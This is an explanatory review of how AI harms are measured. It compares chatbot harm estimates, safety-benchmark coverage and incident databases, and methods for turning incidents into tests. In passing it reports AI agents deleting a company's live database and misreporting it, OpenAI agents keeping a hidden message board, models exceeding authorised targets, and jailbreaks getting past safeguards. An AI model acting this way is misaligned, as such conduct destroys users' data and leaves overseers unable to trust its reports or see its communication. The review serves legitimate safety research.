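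3. **Harm.** OpenAI also published results on how often its models gave undesired replies in difficult conversations of this kind. Mengesha and colleagues put the share at about 60 percent until July 2025, 20 percent in August and September, and 8 percent for the rest of the year. This gives about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harmful conversations rose about 1.7-fold while exposure tripled, so the share of conversations that were harmful fell from 60 to about 33 percent. The classification is therefore "mitigating", with medium confidence.

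Mengesha and colleagues assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They drew many random values within those margins and classified each draw. The final weights were 58.6 percent for mitigating, 31.6 percent for unclassifiable and 9.8 percent for escalating.

Under the method's assumptions, there is about an 82 percent chance that harm per conversation fell and about a 14 percent chance that it rose. The 58.6 percent figure is lower than the chance of a fall because the method then moves weight to "unclassifiable" when the direction of a trend is in doubt. All these percentages are rough because they depend on margins that are themselves rough guesses.

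Comparing whole years also hides a reversal. On the study's figures, chatbots gave about 30,600 undesired replies a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15 percent × 60 percent) and 29,200 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15 percent × 8 percent). The weekly number must have climbed until July 2025 and then dropped steeply, which the reported 1.7-fold rise in harm doesn't show. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

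The "harm" in this study is also a failure mode, because it consists of what the chatbot wrote. Nobody knows how many of the 4 million conversations were followed by an injury. The estimate also treats all users alike, although most of the publicised suicides involved teenagers. Mengesha and colleagues suggest separate studies of teenagers and of companion chatbots, where the trend could differ.

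The most doubtful step is applying OpenAI's results to every chatbot. Suppose a third of the conversations in 2025 took place with other companies' products, and those didn't improve at all. The overall share of bad replies would then have fallen from 60 percent to about 42, instead of to 33. A different definition of a bad reply could reverse the trend, however. In Nepal and colleagues' tests, newer chatbots were quicker to stop recommending help, so a study that counted this as the harm might well find that the rate rose.

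### Does reporting bias stay the same from year to year?

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than absolute numbers because stable biases cancel out. The argument is sound, but it applies only when the biases are stable. If a database records 5 percent of harms in each of two years, each count is 20 times too low, but the ratio of the second count to the first is correct. If the share recorded rises from 5 percent in the first year to 10 percent in the second, that ratio is twice what it should be.

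There are good reasons to doubt that news-based counts capture a constant share of harms. Even if the number of harms stayed the same, the entire rise from 149 to 362 incidents in the AI Index could result from the AI Incident Database (AIID) recording just under 10 percent of them instead of 4 percent. Growing public awareness, new submitters and changes in editorial rules all affect that share, and the count for the newest year is always the least complete.

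Two sources on the same harm can also show different trends. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors, they got a harm count of six for 2022 and between 15 and 71 for 2024. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases in each of those years. The share of cases captured must have changed in at least one of the two collections, and Mengesha and colleagues treated the question as unclassifiable.

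Larger datasets have the same weakness. In the telecoms company Verizon's yearly data on security breaches, the number at large financial firms fell from 117 to 50, while the number across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall mostly to noise and to changes in which organisations contribute data. The FBI's report on internet crime first included a section on AI in 2025. That section counted about 4,400 investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI, but there is no equivalent section for 2024.

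Counts of deliberate attacks are especially hard to turn into rates, because attackers don't announce their attempts and most failed ones go unreported. An analyst may be able to count some victims of deepfake scams, but not the people who received a scam message and ignored it.

The chatbot study avoids most of these problems by not relying on news, but it depends on OpenAI's measurements being equally accurate for both years. OpenAI published the 0.15 percent figure once, in October 2025. An error in it would change the estimated number of conversations but not the share that went badly, because the study uses the same figure to calculate both harm and exposure. The 60 percent figure matters more. It covers all of 2024, although OpenAI published no results for models older than GPT-4o. If the true share in 2024 was closer to 33 percent, there was no improvement. Data from other companies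 would help check this, but as of May 2026 Google had not published even the share of Gemini users who have such conversations.

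## Which failures the benchmarks and the incident records leave out

A failure can stay out of public view because no benchmark tests for it, no incident database records it, or both. Coverage is the share of relevant failures that a benchmark or database can register. Nobody has a complete list of the ways AI systems fail, so researchers have to measure coverage against a list they choose, such as the risks in a legal code or the events in the news, and the result depends on which list they use.

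### What 210 safety benchmarks test

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks using a grid from risk management to find out which risks they test. The grid classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them from evidence.

| Category | Aware of it | Understand it | Example of a test | Benchmarks |
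|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | A fixed set of prompts that tend to draw toxic replies | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Yes | No | A program that keeps rewriting prompts until one gets past the safeguards | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | A test on data unlike the system's training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | No | No | A simulation in which several models interact, to see what happens | 2 |

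In 170 of the benchmarks (81 percent), the builders test a risk they already know about, with triggers they set in advance. A typical example is a fixed list of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

The count of two in the last row is partly to be expected, because someone has to think of a failure before writing items to test for it. One exploratory study had language models write new tests and found sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A sycophancy benchmark built now would test a known risk. Yu and colleagues still want benchmark builders to do more open-ended searches for failures, because undiscovered ones can hurt people.

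The five "unknown knowns" show a gap that would be easier to close. Machine learning researchers have long documented that systems perform worse on data unlike their training data, and safety test builders could write test items for this problem today.

Yu and colleagues also found that 143 of the 210 benchmarks (68 percent) test the model with single, isolated messages, and 166 (79 percent) report the share of passes or failures as their main or only result. At least 99 benchmarks must therefore do both. Their results can't show that a conversation got worse after the fifth message, or that one failure was far more dangerous than another.

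Only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity. For 14 of these, the builders justify the levels with earlier research, an industry standard or a policy on acceptable use. The rest rely on the builders' own judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. For 72 of the 210 benchmarks, the builders document which risks are missing. For the other 138, readers have to work this out from the items.

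Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and say the exact counts indicate trends. Another team might judge differently what people were "aware" of, but known risks would remain the majority unless that team moved at least 65 benchmarks out of the first row.

### Mapping benchmark questions to the EU's list

The code of practice that accompanies the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models lists 13 capabilities and nine propensities that developers should consider when assessing systemic risk. A capability is something a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack, and a propensity is something it tends to do, such as stating falsehoods as fact. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) counts how many questions in well-known benchmarks test each capability and propensity.

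1. **Choosing benchmarks.** They read the public reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and listed the benchmarks these companies used. They kept five that seemed relevant to the code: MMLU, BBQ, TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA and Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions. Together the six have 194,955 questions.
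2. **Labelling a sample.** Experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled 597 questions, at least 30 from each benchmark, with every capability and propensity that the question tests.
3. **Choosing a model.** Three language models labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts, with a kappa of .75 for capabilities and .82 for propensities.
4. **Labelling everything.** Gemini then labelled all 194,955 questions.

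MMLU supplies 59 percent of the questions, so it would dominate a simple total. Prandi and colleagues therefore also calculated, for each label, the percentage of each benchmark's questions that had it, and averaged the six percentages. These averages add up to more than 100 percent because a question can have several labels.

| Capability or propensity | Questions | Average share |
|---|---|---|
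| Stating falsehoods as fact ("hallucination") | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
| Using capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 | 12.4% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
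| Evading human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 | 0% |
| Automated AI research | 0 | 0% |

Gemini also found no questions on collusion or conflict between AI systems.

These benchmarks cover the common failures less well than the large numbers suggest. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination, so they can't distinguish a model that guesses from one that confidently invents a source. Prandi and colleagues also note that the 813 questions on misalignment with human values mostly test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

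The 12.4 percent for harmful use is doubtful too. Nearly all of it comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where Gemini gave this label to 1,852 of the 2,500 questions. It seems unlikely that three-quarters of these expert exam questions test whether a model tends to use its abilities harmfully. Exactly 1,852 questions in the same benchmark also have the hallucination label, so Gemini may have given both labels to one large block of questions.

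The zeros are more trustworthy. In the sample, Gemini missed about a quarter of the capability labels that the experts had given. If the benchmarks contained ten questions on evading oversight, and Gemini had an independent 24 percent chance of missing each one, the chance of it missing all ten would be less than one in a million. This assumes Gemini detects this subject as well as it does others, which nobody could check if the sample contained no such questions. Even if Gemini did overlook a handful of questions, they would provide very little coverage in a set of 194,955.

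BBQ supplies 54,202 of the bias questions, or 96.4 percent, so any weakness in it affects almost all the evidence on bias in this collection. It covers nine characteristics, such as race and gender, from a mainly Western point of view, and its accuracy score may partly measure reasoning.

Prandi and colleagues then grouped the labels under the code's four systemic risks. On their count, 88.2 percent of the questions concern harmful manipulation, 1.7 percent chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8 percent cyberattacks, and 0.4 percent loss of control. The code doesn't link its lists in this way, so the grouping is their own judgement.

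The 88.2 percent figure is misleading because it includes questions on hallucination and bias. Only 0.3 percent of the questions are labeled as manipulation itself. The figure for loss of control is also too high, because 813 of its 844 questions are on misalignment, and those are mostly about moral philosophy.

### Evaluations outside the six benchmarks

These results cover six benchmarks, not everything that developers test. The choice of these six explains part of the gap. According to Prandi and colleagues' survey, OpenAI and Anthropic use a test from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but it isn't among the six. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding benchmarks because they considered them to have little direct relevance to safety, although writing software is a large part of AI research.

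A stronger objection is that laboratories and public institutes test for dangerous capabilities in other ways. Multiple-choice questions are a poor test of whether an agent would evade its supervisors, so it is unsurprising that MMLU has none on the subject. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that companies commission specialised evaluations, often confidential, from organisations such as METR and Apollo, but reply that these aren't part of a standard system of public accountability.

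That answer is right about confidential tests, because outsiders can't check the tasks, the number of trials or the failures. It is weaker where evaluators publish their results. METR's time horizons and OpenAI's results on models that went beyond their authorised target are both directly relevant to autonomy, and the six benchmarks had five questions on that subject.

Researchers have also assembled more relevant public tests since 2025. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks under the same four systemic risks and ran them on 18 models. One of the four is loss of control, which includes deception and power-seeking. So public benchmarks for that risk exist, but it is hard to tell from the number of items whether they cover self-replication or automated AI research. Emmerson and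 colleagues warn that some harms may be poorly represented or missing.

To find failures that a single fixed wording would miss, they also rephrased each item in several ways and placed it in a simulated work setting with documents, earlier messages and some pressure to finish a task. When they counted only a model's lowest score on each item, overall scores were 14 to 37 points lower than when they averaged its scores across all versions.

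Part of that drop is arithmetic, since the lowest of several scores can't be higher than their average. The rewriting may also have changed what some of the questions test. A human reviewer compared a sample of the new versions with the originals and judged that 83 percent still tested the same harm, with the lowest share for manipulation. Still, a drop that large is a reason to distrust a safety score based on one version of each question.

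Even with better tests, readers may still not notice what the tests leave out. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their public dashboard of results. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it does not represent.

### Risks that developers name and harms that people report

Developers can only test for failures they think of, and the warnings they publish give some idea of what those failures are. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* examined 461,181 model cards, the documents that describe models on Hugging Face, as of July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85 percent of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template blank. The cards whose risk sections had real content mentioned risks 37,401 times.

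The researchers used GPT-4o to sort both these mentions and 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database (AIID) into the seven domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository.

| Domain | Developers' mentions | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
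| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest mismatch is in malicious use. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15 percent of the incidents. In one case, deepfake videos helped someone cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The closest warning in the model cards was that a video model "outputs realistic faces". A benchmark builder would struggle to write a fraud test from that warning, because most honest users also want realistic faces.

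Academic researchers underemphasized different risks. Of the 967 risks that the MIT repository listed from published frameworks, 17 percent concerned malicious use and 6 percent misinformation, both below their share of incidents. But 18 percent concerned socioeconomic and environmental harm, compared with 4 percent of incidents. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* suggests that researchers are anticipating these harms, which take longer to appear and are harder to trace. If so, the incident records underrepresent them.

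The developers' percentages are only a rough guide to what they worry about. About 96 percent of the risk sections were exact copies of others, and the comparison counts every copy, so a warning on one popular model can appear thousands of times. The model cards come from everyone who publishes on Hugging Face, including hobbyists and large companies, but exclude the internal assessments of companies that keep their models private. On the incident side of the table, news coverage affects which harms are recorded as incidents.

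### When the harmed person isn't the user

Many safety benchmarks score what a model writes to its user, but the person harmed is often someone else. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analysed 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They took the incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC, and left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it. For each incident, two researchers recorded up to two harms, up to two affected groups and every contributing failure, and settled disagreements by discussion.

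Most of the incidents harmed people who hadn't chosen to interact with the system. Those harmed included women whose faces appeared in fake pornography, companies tricked into paying money by an imitation of their director, and magazine editors who had to sort through large numbers of machine-written stories.

Li and colleagues found failures in how people used the system in 301 of the 499 incidents, and malicious use in 198. Development and testing failures contributed to 118 incidents, including 56 with hallucinations. Design failures contributed to 112, mostly because of how companies had collected or used data. Release failures contributed to nine. The totals for use, development and testing, design, and release add up to more than 499 because some incidents had several failures.

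A benchmark can partly test for malicious use by checking whether a model refuses harmful requests. But a request to read two sentences aloud in a particular voice may be harmless or the start of a fraud, depending on what the user does with the recording. People can also modify open models, and a refusal score for the original doesn't apply to the modified version. In the cases where Li and colleagues could identify the software behind fake nude images, it used an open model such as Stable Diffusion.

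Some harms require two failures, and a benchmark may detect only one of them. When a lawyer's court filing cites cases that a language model invented, the lawyer has also failed to check them. A hallucination benchmark would cover the model's mistake but not the lawyer's.

Li and colleagues expect the incident records to miss slow harms, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking or the devaluation of artists' work. Companies also have little reason to publish problems they find during development, so the true ratio of failures of development to failures of use may be less lopsided than the recorded 118 to 301.

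Another study covered 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that most harmed the person using the system and most were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to generative AI. That is plausible, since deepfakes make up many of their cases, but the two studies also used different methods. The other study used language models to classify the incidents, while Li and colleagues coded theirs by hand and assumed the worst outcome when the reports were unclear. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, they coded the case as if the decision had been wrong.

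### Child-related incidents and the claim "safe by benchmark"

The largest of these incident studies, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), collected 1,331 public incidents in which AI harmed someone under 18 or plausibly could have. The OECD's monitor, the automatic collection that Li and colleagues had left out, supplied 1,143 of them (86 percent). AIAAIC supplied 141 and the AIID 47.

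Two coders independently labeled each incident with one harm to the child, one wider harm to society, and one primary failure mode, the failure most directly involved. They then settled their disagreements. They also flagged cases where the reports didn't confirm the harm and they had to assume a worst case (kappa for agreement on this flag was .58). On a random sample of 150 incidents, their agreement on failure modes before discussion was only moderate (alpha .67), so Jiao and colleagues treat the findings on failure modes as provisional.

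The most common harms to the child were to dignity and identity (475 incidents) and to mental health (409). Sexualised images and sexual exploitation together account for 447 incidents, a third of the collection.

A technical failure of the model was the primary cause of only 196 incidents. The primary cause was the way someone deployed, designed or governed the system in 779 incidents and misuse in 297, and these two groups make up 81 percent of the total. The remaining 59 involved privacy or data handling. Jiao and colleagues conclude that evaluating models is necessary but not enough to anticipate the ways children most often come to harm.

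The paper's data don't fully support its title. Jiao and colleagues write that a model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm, but they coded incidents without running any benchmarks on the systems involved. They also didn't record who had developed or deployed each system, so nobody could use their labels to look up its benchmark scores.

Some of the systems had probably never been rated safe by any benchmark. In 2023, students in the Spanish town of Almendralejo made fake nude pictures of classmates with an app sold for that purpose. Other incidents involve TikTok's recommendation algorithm or a robotaxi, which chatbot benchmarks don't cover. To test the claim directly, researchers could take incidents where the model is known, run the same version on safety benchmarks, and compare its scores with those of similar models without such incidents.

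The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that tests of single replies can't detect some harms. The girls in Almendralejo never used the app, so no test of how it treats its users would have protected them. In another case, a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a Character.AI chatbot. Jiao and colleagues point out that such a conversation can end in harm even if no single reply breaks a rule.

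The number of incidents, out of 1,331, that benchmarks cannot test for depends heavily on one label. Jiao and colleagues count the most common failure mode, "violation of contextual norms" (398 incidents), as a failure of deployment. Their example is Snap's chatbot, which discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. But a benchmark can test for that behavior, as *SAFE-Teen* did with romantic and sexual boundaries.

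Li and colleagues used a similar label for systems that fail to meet users' expectations, and put it under development and evaluation. The two labels differ slightly in meaning, but comparing them suggests an upper limit on how far the totals could shift.

| Type of primary failure | As coded | If all 398 were failures of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, design and governance | 779 (59%) | 381 (29%) |
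| Misuse | 297 (22%) | 297 (22%) |
| Model | 196 (15%) | 594 (45%) |
| Privacy and data handling | 59 (4%) | 59 (4%) |

The share for deployment and misuse would fall from 81 to 51 percent. The true figure is probably in between, because some of the 398 incidents concern a school or company that used a system where it shouldn't have. Disagreement between the coders is less likely to distort these totals. They disagreed most about whether an incident violated norms or regulations, and whether a use was improper or malicious, but in both cases the two labels belong to the same row.

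Recording only one primary failure per incident also hides the role of institutions. When a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a weapon, Jiao and colleagues coded the case as a model reliability failure, with the lack of human confirmation as a contributing factor. News outlets reported that staff had cancelled the alert. The reliability label leaves out the school's failure to tell the principal about the cancellation.

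### Six kinds of failure

Benchmarks and incident records both miss most slow harms, but each can reveal some failures that the other misses. None of the six benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP* had a question on evading human oversight, and the public learned about the OpenAI agents' hidden message board through the break-in at Hugging Face. Benchmarks are needed to test whether a model can help make a biological weapon, because nobody should have to wait for an incident to find out.

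The table compares the failures that each instrument's design allows it to record. Whether a particular failure is recorded also depends on the people who write the benchmark items or report the harm.

| Kind of failure | Example | Benchmarks | Incident records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | A dangerous reply once in 100,000 conversations | Usually miss it; 300 trials without a failure rule out only rates of about 1% or more | Can include it, because millions of people use the system, but only if someone notices the harm and reports it |
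| Multi-turn | A chatbot that a teenager comes to depend on over months | 68% of the safety benchmarks in the review use single messages; others test longer conversations, but months are hard to simulate | Can include the outcome, usually with only excerpts from the conversation |
| Institutional | A school that doesn't pass on a cancelled alert | Miss it, unless the test includes the staff and their procedures | Can include it if the sources describe the procedure, though labels for technical causes leave it out |
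| Slow | People who lose skills because they rely on AI | Miss it; testers would have to follow the same people for years | Mostly miss it, because there is no single event to record |
| Catastrophic | An attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make | Can test for the capability in advance, but not for the harm; the six benchmarks had 17 relevant questions | Have nothing to record before it happens, except near misses and hazards |
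| Not yet seen | A new kind of failure among cooperating agents | Miss it, unless the builders search openly, as in 2 of the 210 safety benchmarks | Can include the first case, but only after the event and perhaps under a label that doesn't fit |

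## Using incident records to build tests and test scores to estimate harm

Researchers can fill some of these gaps by using benchmarks and incident records together. They can turn a recorded incident into a test for other systems, or combine a test score with the amount of real use to estimate unrecorded harm.

### From a deleted database to a test

McGregor started the AI Incident Database because companies kept repeating the same mistakes. A record can prevent a repeat only if someone checks whether their own system would fail in the same way, and a test built from the record is one way to check. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used a five-step process to build such tests for AI agents, with language models doing most of the building. One of their cases is the July 2025 incident in which a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a company's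 live database.

1. Select a case and check it. They compared 253 reports with the most detailed sources available and had to correct 76. Another two conflicted with their sources. In one of these, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation blamed human error.
2. Extract the mechanism. The Replit report blames a database that the agent's development work shared with the live site.
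3. Write the variants. The builders made two offline copies of a small software project. In one copy, running the project's automatic checks wipes the live database. In the other, which serves as a control, the checks use a temporary database. The copies are otherwise identical.
4. Set a pass criterion. After each run, a program looks at whether the live data is still there. It ignores the agent's own account, because agents sometimes misreport what they did, as Replit's agent did.
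5. Test again after a fix, by rerunning both copies with a new model or safeguard.

Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the shared database and in none of the 15 control runs. This is good evidence that a shared database can lead an agent to do this kind of damage, but weaker evidence about what happened at Replit, because the researchers had no access to the company's logs and tested different models.

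Across 108 tests based on 96 incidents, five models made the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of runs, compared with at most 1 percent of control runs. In 89 percent of the tests, the reported harm occurred in at least one run. Wang and colleagues count an incident as "not reproduced" only if no run ends in harm, so this figure includes tests in which harm was occasional.

Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its user wanted but missed an ordinary hazard. Many agent benchmarks test agents only against attacks, such as instructions hidden in a web page. Kumar and colleagues found that all 1,054 cases in one such benchmark involve an attacker, while their incident registry includes 92 failures without one.

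### A child-safety test from incidents and expert guidance

*Child Safety in Generative AI* (Kong, 2026) combines incident records with expert guidance. Kong drew a first list of hazards from five guides by the American Psychological Association and two child-safety organisations, then searched the AIID and AIAAIC by keyword, reviewed about 250 incidents and kept 90. Most fitted hazards the experts had already named. The final list has six categories: education, exploitation, harmful content, mental health, privacy and relationships.

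The test covers only education. In 13 of the education incidents, someone had interacted with an AI system. Kong gave a language model the title and description of each incident and had it write five harmful requests that a student might have made. Of the 65 requests, 37 were about cheating. Kong added 65 harmless requests and gave all 130 to three versions of Llama Guard, a model that labels messages as safe or unsafe.

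The three versions caught only 48 to 51 percent of the unsafe requests. The best one labelled 72 percent of all requests correctly, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 7 percent of the harmless ones. Kong reports that larger versions did better, but the difference between 48 and 51 percent is about two requests.

A low score here may reflect a disagreement about what "unsafe" means. Llama Guard's developers trained it on their own list of safety risks, which may not include cheating on a maths test. Kong acknowledges that the definition of unsafe content is vague and wants educators to help settle it.

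The test also doesn't capture part of how the incidents happened. Eleven of the requests concern inaccurate knowledge, where the danger usually lies in a false answer, and a test that examines only the student's request can't detect one.

### Tests from real conversations and case histories

Another approach is to build tests from the original conversations. Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *RealHarm*, reviewed more than 700 incidents and kept 68 for which all or much of a harmful chatbot conversation was public. They also wrote a corrected version of each conversation, changing only the chatbot's replies. They then tested whether ten moderation systems, which are meant to block harmful messages, would flag the originals but not the corrected versions. They gave three general-purpose models the same task for comparison. The table shows five of the results.

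| System | Harmful conversations caught, of 68 | Corrected versions flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| GPT-4o, instructed to moderate | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |

The percentages in the last column differ from the published ones. For LLM Guard, Le Jeune and colleagues give a false positive rate of 40 percent, but they divided the 35 false alarms by the 87 conversations that the system flagged. The correct denominator for a false positive rate is the number of safe conversations, which is 68.

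GPT-4o's result may be too favourable because it drafted the corrected replies, which people then edited, and because its instructions listed the dataset's own hazard categories. Some moderation systems scored low partly because they were not designed to catch every kind of harm in the dataset. More than a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which a filter can hardly detect without access to the facts.

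Sixty-eight conversations are too few for precise comparisons, and Le Jeune and colleagues warn against using the collection as a quantitative benchmark. A larger test needs variants of each case. Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, 2025) started with 18 real cases in which a chatbot had reportedly contributed to serious psychological harm, such as suicide or psychosis. They reduced each case to what the chatbot did and what followed. For each case, GPT-5 wrote five scenarios with the same pattern for each of 24 groups defined by age, gender and income, which made 120 scenarios per case and 2,160 in total.

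The researchers ran every scenario with four models, which gave 8,640 conversations. The simulated user's condition worsened over three to five stages taken from clinical research. GPT-5-mini classified 37 percent of the rated replies as making further harm more likely.

That figure can't be read as a rate of harm in ordinary use, because every scenario is based on a severe case. The judge also evaluated each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could have missed replies that were harmful only in context. The 2,160 scenarios contain only 18 original patterns of harm, and adding more variants would only show how a model handles those same patterns with different users.

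### Testing again after a fix

News reports often describe how people responded to an incident. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, extracted such responses from 6,893 of 9,705 articles about AI incidents. They had to add categories such as "Avoidance & Denial" to an existing list of responses. Even when a company changes its system, the article may not show whether the change worked.

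A developer with a recording of a failure can use it to test a fix. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes software that records every point at which an agent calls a model, uses a tool or chooses its next step. The developer can then replay the recorded model output while running new code for the tool. In one example, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 of shares, but the tool read the amount as 1,000 shares and sold about $190,000 worth. A test that replays the recording fails with the original tool and passes once the developer adds a limit.

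The method gave the expected result for all six incidents that Chawla and Koul tried. But they wrote the incidents, fixes and tests together and simulated the models, so this shows that the mechanism works but not how many real faults it would catch. Each test also covers only one input, so a fix that blocks the sale of 1,000 shares but allows a mistaken sale of 500 could pass.

Replaying a recording also repeats the old model's decision, so it doesn't test whether a new model would decide differently. Wang and colleagues let the model decide again. After each tool output, they tried adding a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, such as that the project's checks would delete the live database. Harm fell for all five models, to 2 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Harm stayed between 83 and 98 percent with a note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard, so the extra text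 alone doesn't explain the improvement. But somebody has to know about the hazard to write the warning.

Variants matter here too, because some safeguards blocked harmful actions by matching their text, and rephrased attacks got past them. When the agent had to ask the user for confirmation, none of the five models caused harm.

### Old failures, biased records and training to the test

Tests built from incidents can cover only failures that have already harmed, or nearly harmed, someone. They are still useful as long as systems repeat old failures, as the five models in Wang and colleagues' study often did. Test builders can use expert guidance to add hazards that haven't yet produced a public incident, but these tests can't replace an open-ended search for new kinds of failure.

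The tests also have the same biases as the records. Le Jeune and colleagues kept fewer than one in ten of the incidents they reviewed. They looked for harm to the company that ran the chatbot, and in almost 90 percent of cases the harm was to its reputation, so failures that drew no publicity are mostly missing. Test builders can reduce the problem by reporting the result for each case separately, since an average depends on which incidents became public.

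As with any benchmark, developers can also train their models on published tests, so test builders need private or fresh variants. These are easier to write when the builders have described the incident's mechanism separately from the test's wording. For the Replit case, they could change the software, company and task but keep the shared database.

Testers can use the control copy to detect a crude form of this training. A model that had learned never to run a project's checks would leave the live database intact, but it would also fail to finish the job in the safe copy. Testers would notice this only if they recorded whether the agent completed its task as well as whether it did harm.

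### Weighting refusals by how often people ask

Going from scores to harm, the simplest calculation accounts for how common each kind of request is. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed the 210 safety benchmarks, propose this formula:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of all real requests that fall into a given category. One example takes Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates from AIR 2024, a safety benchmark based on laws and company policies, and prevalences from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

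| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Answered requests per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 1,200 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 11,500 |

The model answers 19.4 percent of the requests for sexual content, and 0.194 × 0.0593 is about 0.0115, or 11,500 per million. The refusal rates for violence and sexual content are four points apart, but the estimated frequencies differ almost tenfold.

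The table in the paper's main text has an error in its rows for violence and sexual content. It lists violence with a refusal rate of 80.6 percent and a result of 11,500 per million, and sexual content with 84.8 percent and 1,200 per million. The printed prevalences and refusal rates would instead give about 1,500 for violence and 9,000 for sexual content. The appendix suggests that the main text swapped the two rows' refusal rates and results, because it lists them the other way round with the same prevalences, and its arithmetic is correct. Swapping the prevalences would also make the main table's arithmetic work, but it wouldn't match the appendix. The largest figure therefore belongs to sexual content, not violence.

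The formula counts every refusal as safe, which is doubtful for self-harm, where a bare refusal may leave a person in danger without help. It also counts every other reply as harmful. This includes ambiguous replies, which get half a point in AIR 2024, because only replies with a full point count as refusals.

The formula also assumes that the test items resemble real requests. Language models wrote most of the AIR 2024 prompts, with human review, and a real request in the same category may be milder or easier to refuse. WildChat's users may differ from the users of another product, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge this sampling bias. But the order of the categories is fairly robust, because the estimate for sexual content would have to be almost ten times too high before violence ranked above it.

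Weighting can change which model looks safer. Claude 3 Opus refused 84.4 percent of the benchmark's requests and Haiku 82.7 percent, but Opus refused a smaller share of the sexual content than Haiku did, and that was the most common of the four categories. The four estimates add up to about 20,000 answered requests per million for Opus and 12,800 for Haiku.

Frequency doesn't measure severity. If one harmful answer about self-harm were more than about 1,000 times as bad as one answer with sexual content, self-harm would be the larger problem even at 11 cases per million.

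### From a failure rate to a lawsuit

Yu and colleagues go further and estimate what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized chatbot company each year. They multiply the number of requests by four other factors.

| Factor | Value | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per year, from 1,000 daily users with about ten requests each | 3.6 million | 3.6 million requests |
| Share that are jailbreaks | 1% | 36,000 jailbreaks |
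| Share of copyright jailbreaks that succeed | 0.6% | 216 violations |
| Share of violations that lead to a lawsuit | 0.2% | 0.43 lawsuits |
| Typical award | $31,591 | About $14,000 |

The company would face a lawsuit roughly every two years and pay about $14,000 a year on average. Yu and colleagues round every factor to a power or half-power of ten, which gives $10,000 a year. They present this to illustrate the method, not as a forecast.

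Only the 0.6 percent comes from a benchmark. It is the success rate of jailbreaks against GPT-4 Turbo in HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests. No figure for copyright was available, so the 1 percent is the share of WildChat requests on any subject that match well-known jailbreak patterns. If only one jailbreak in 20 sought copyrighted material, the estimate would fall to about $700. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out requests for copyrighted text that don't use a jailbreak.

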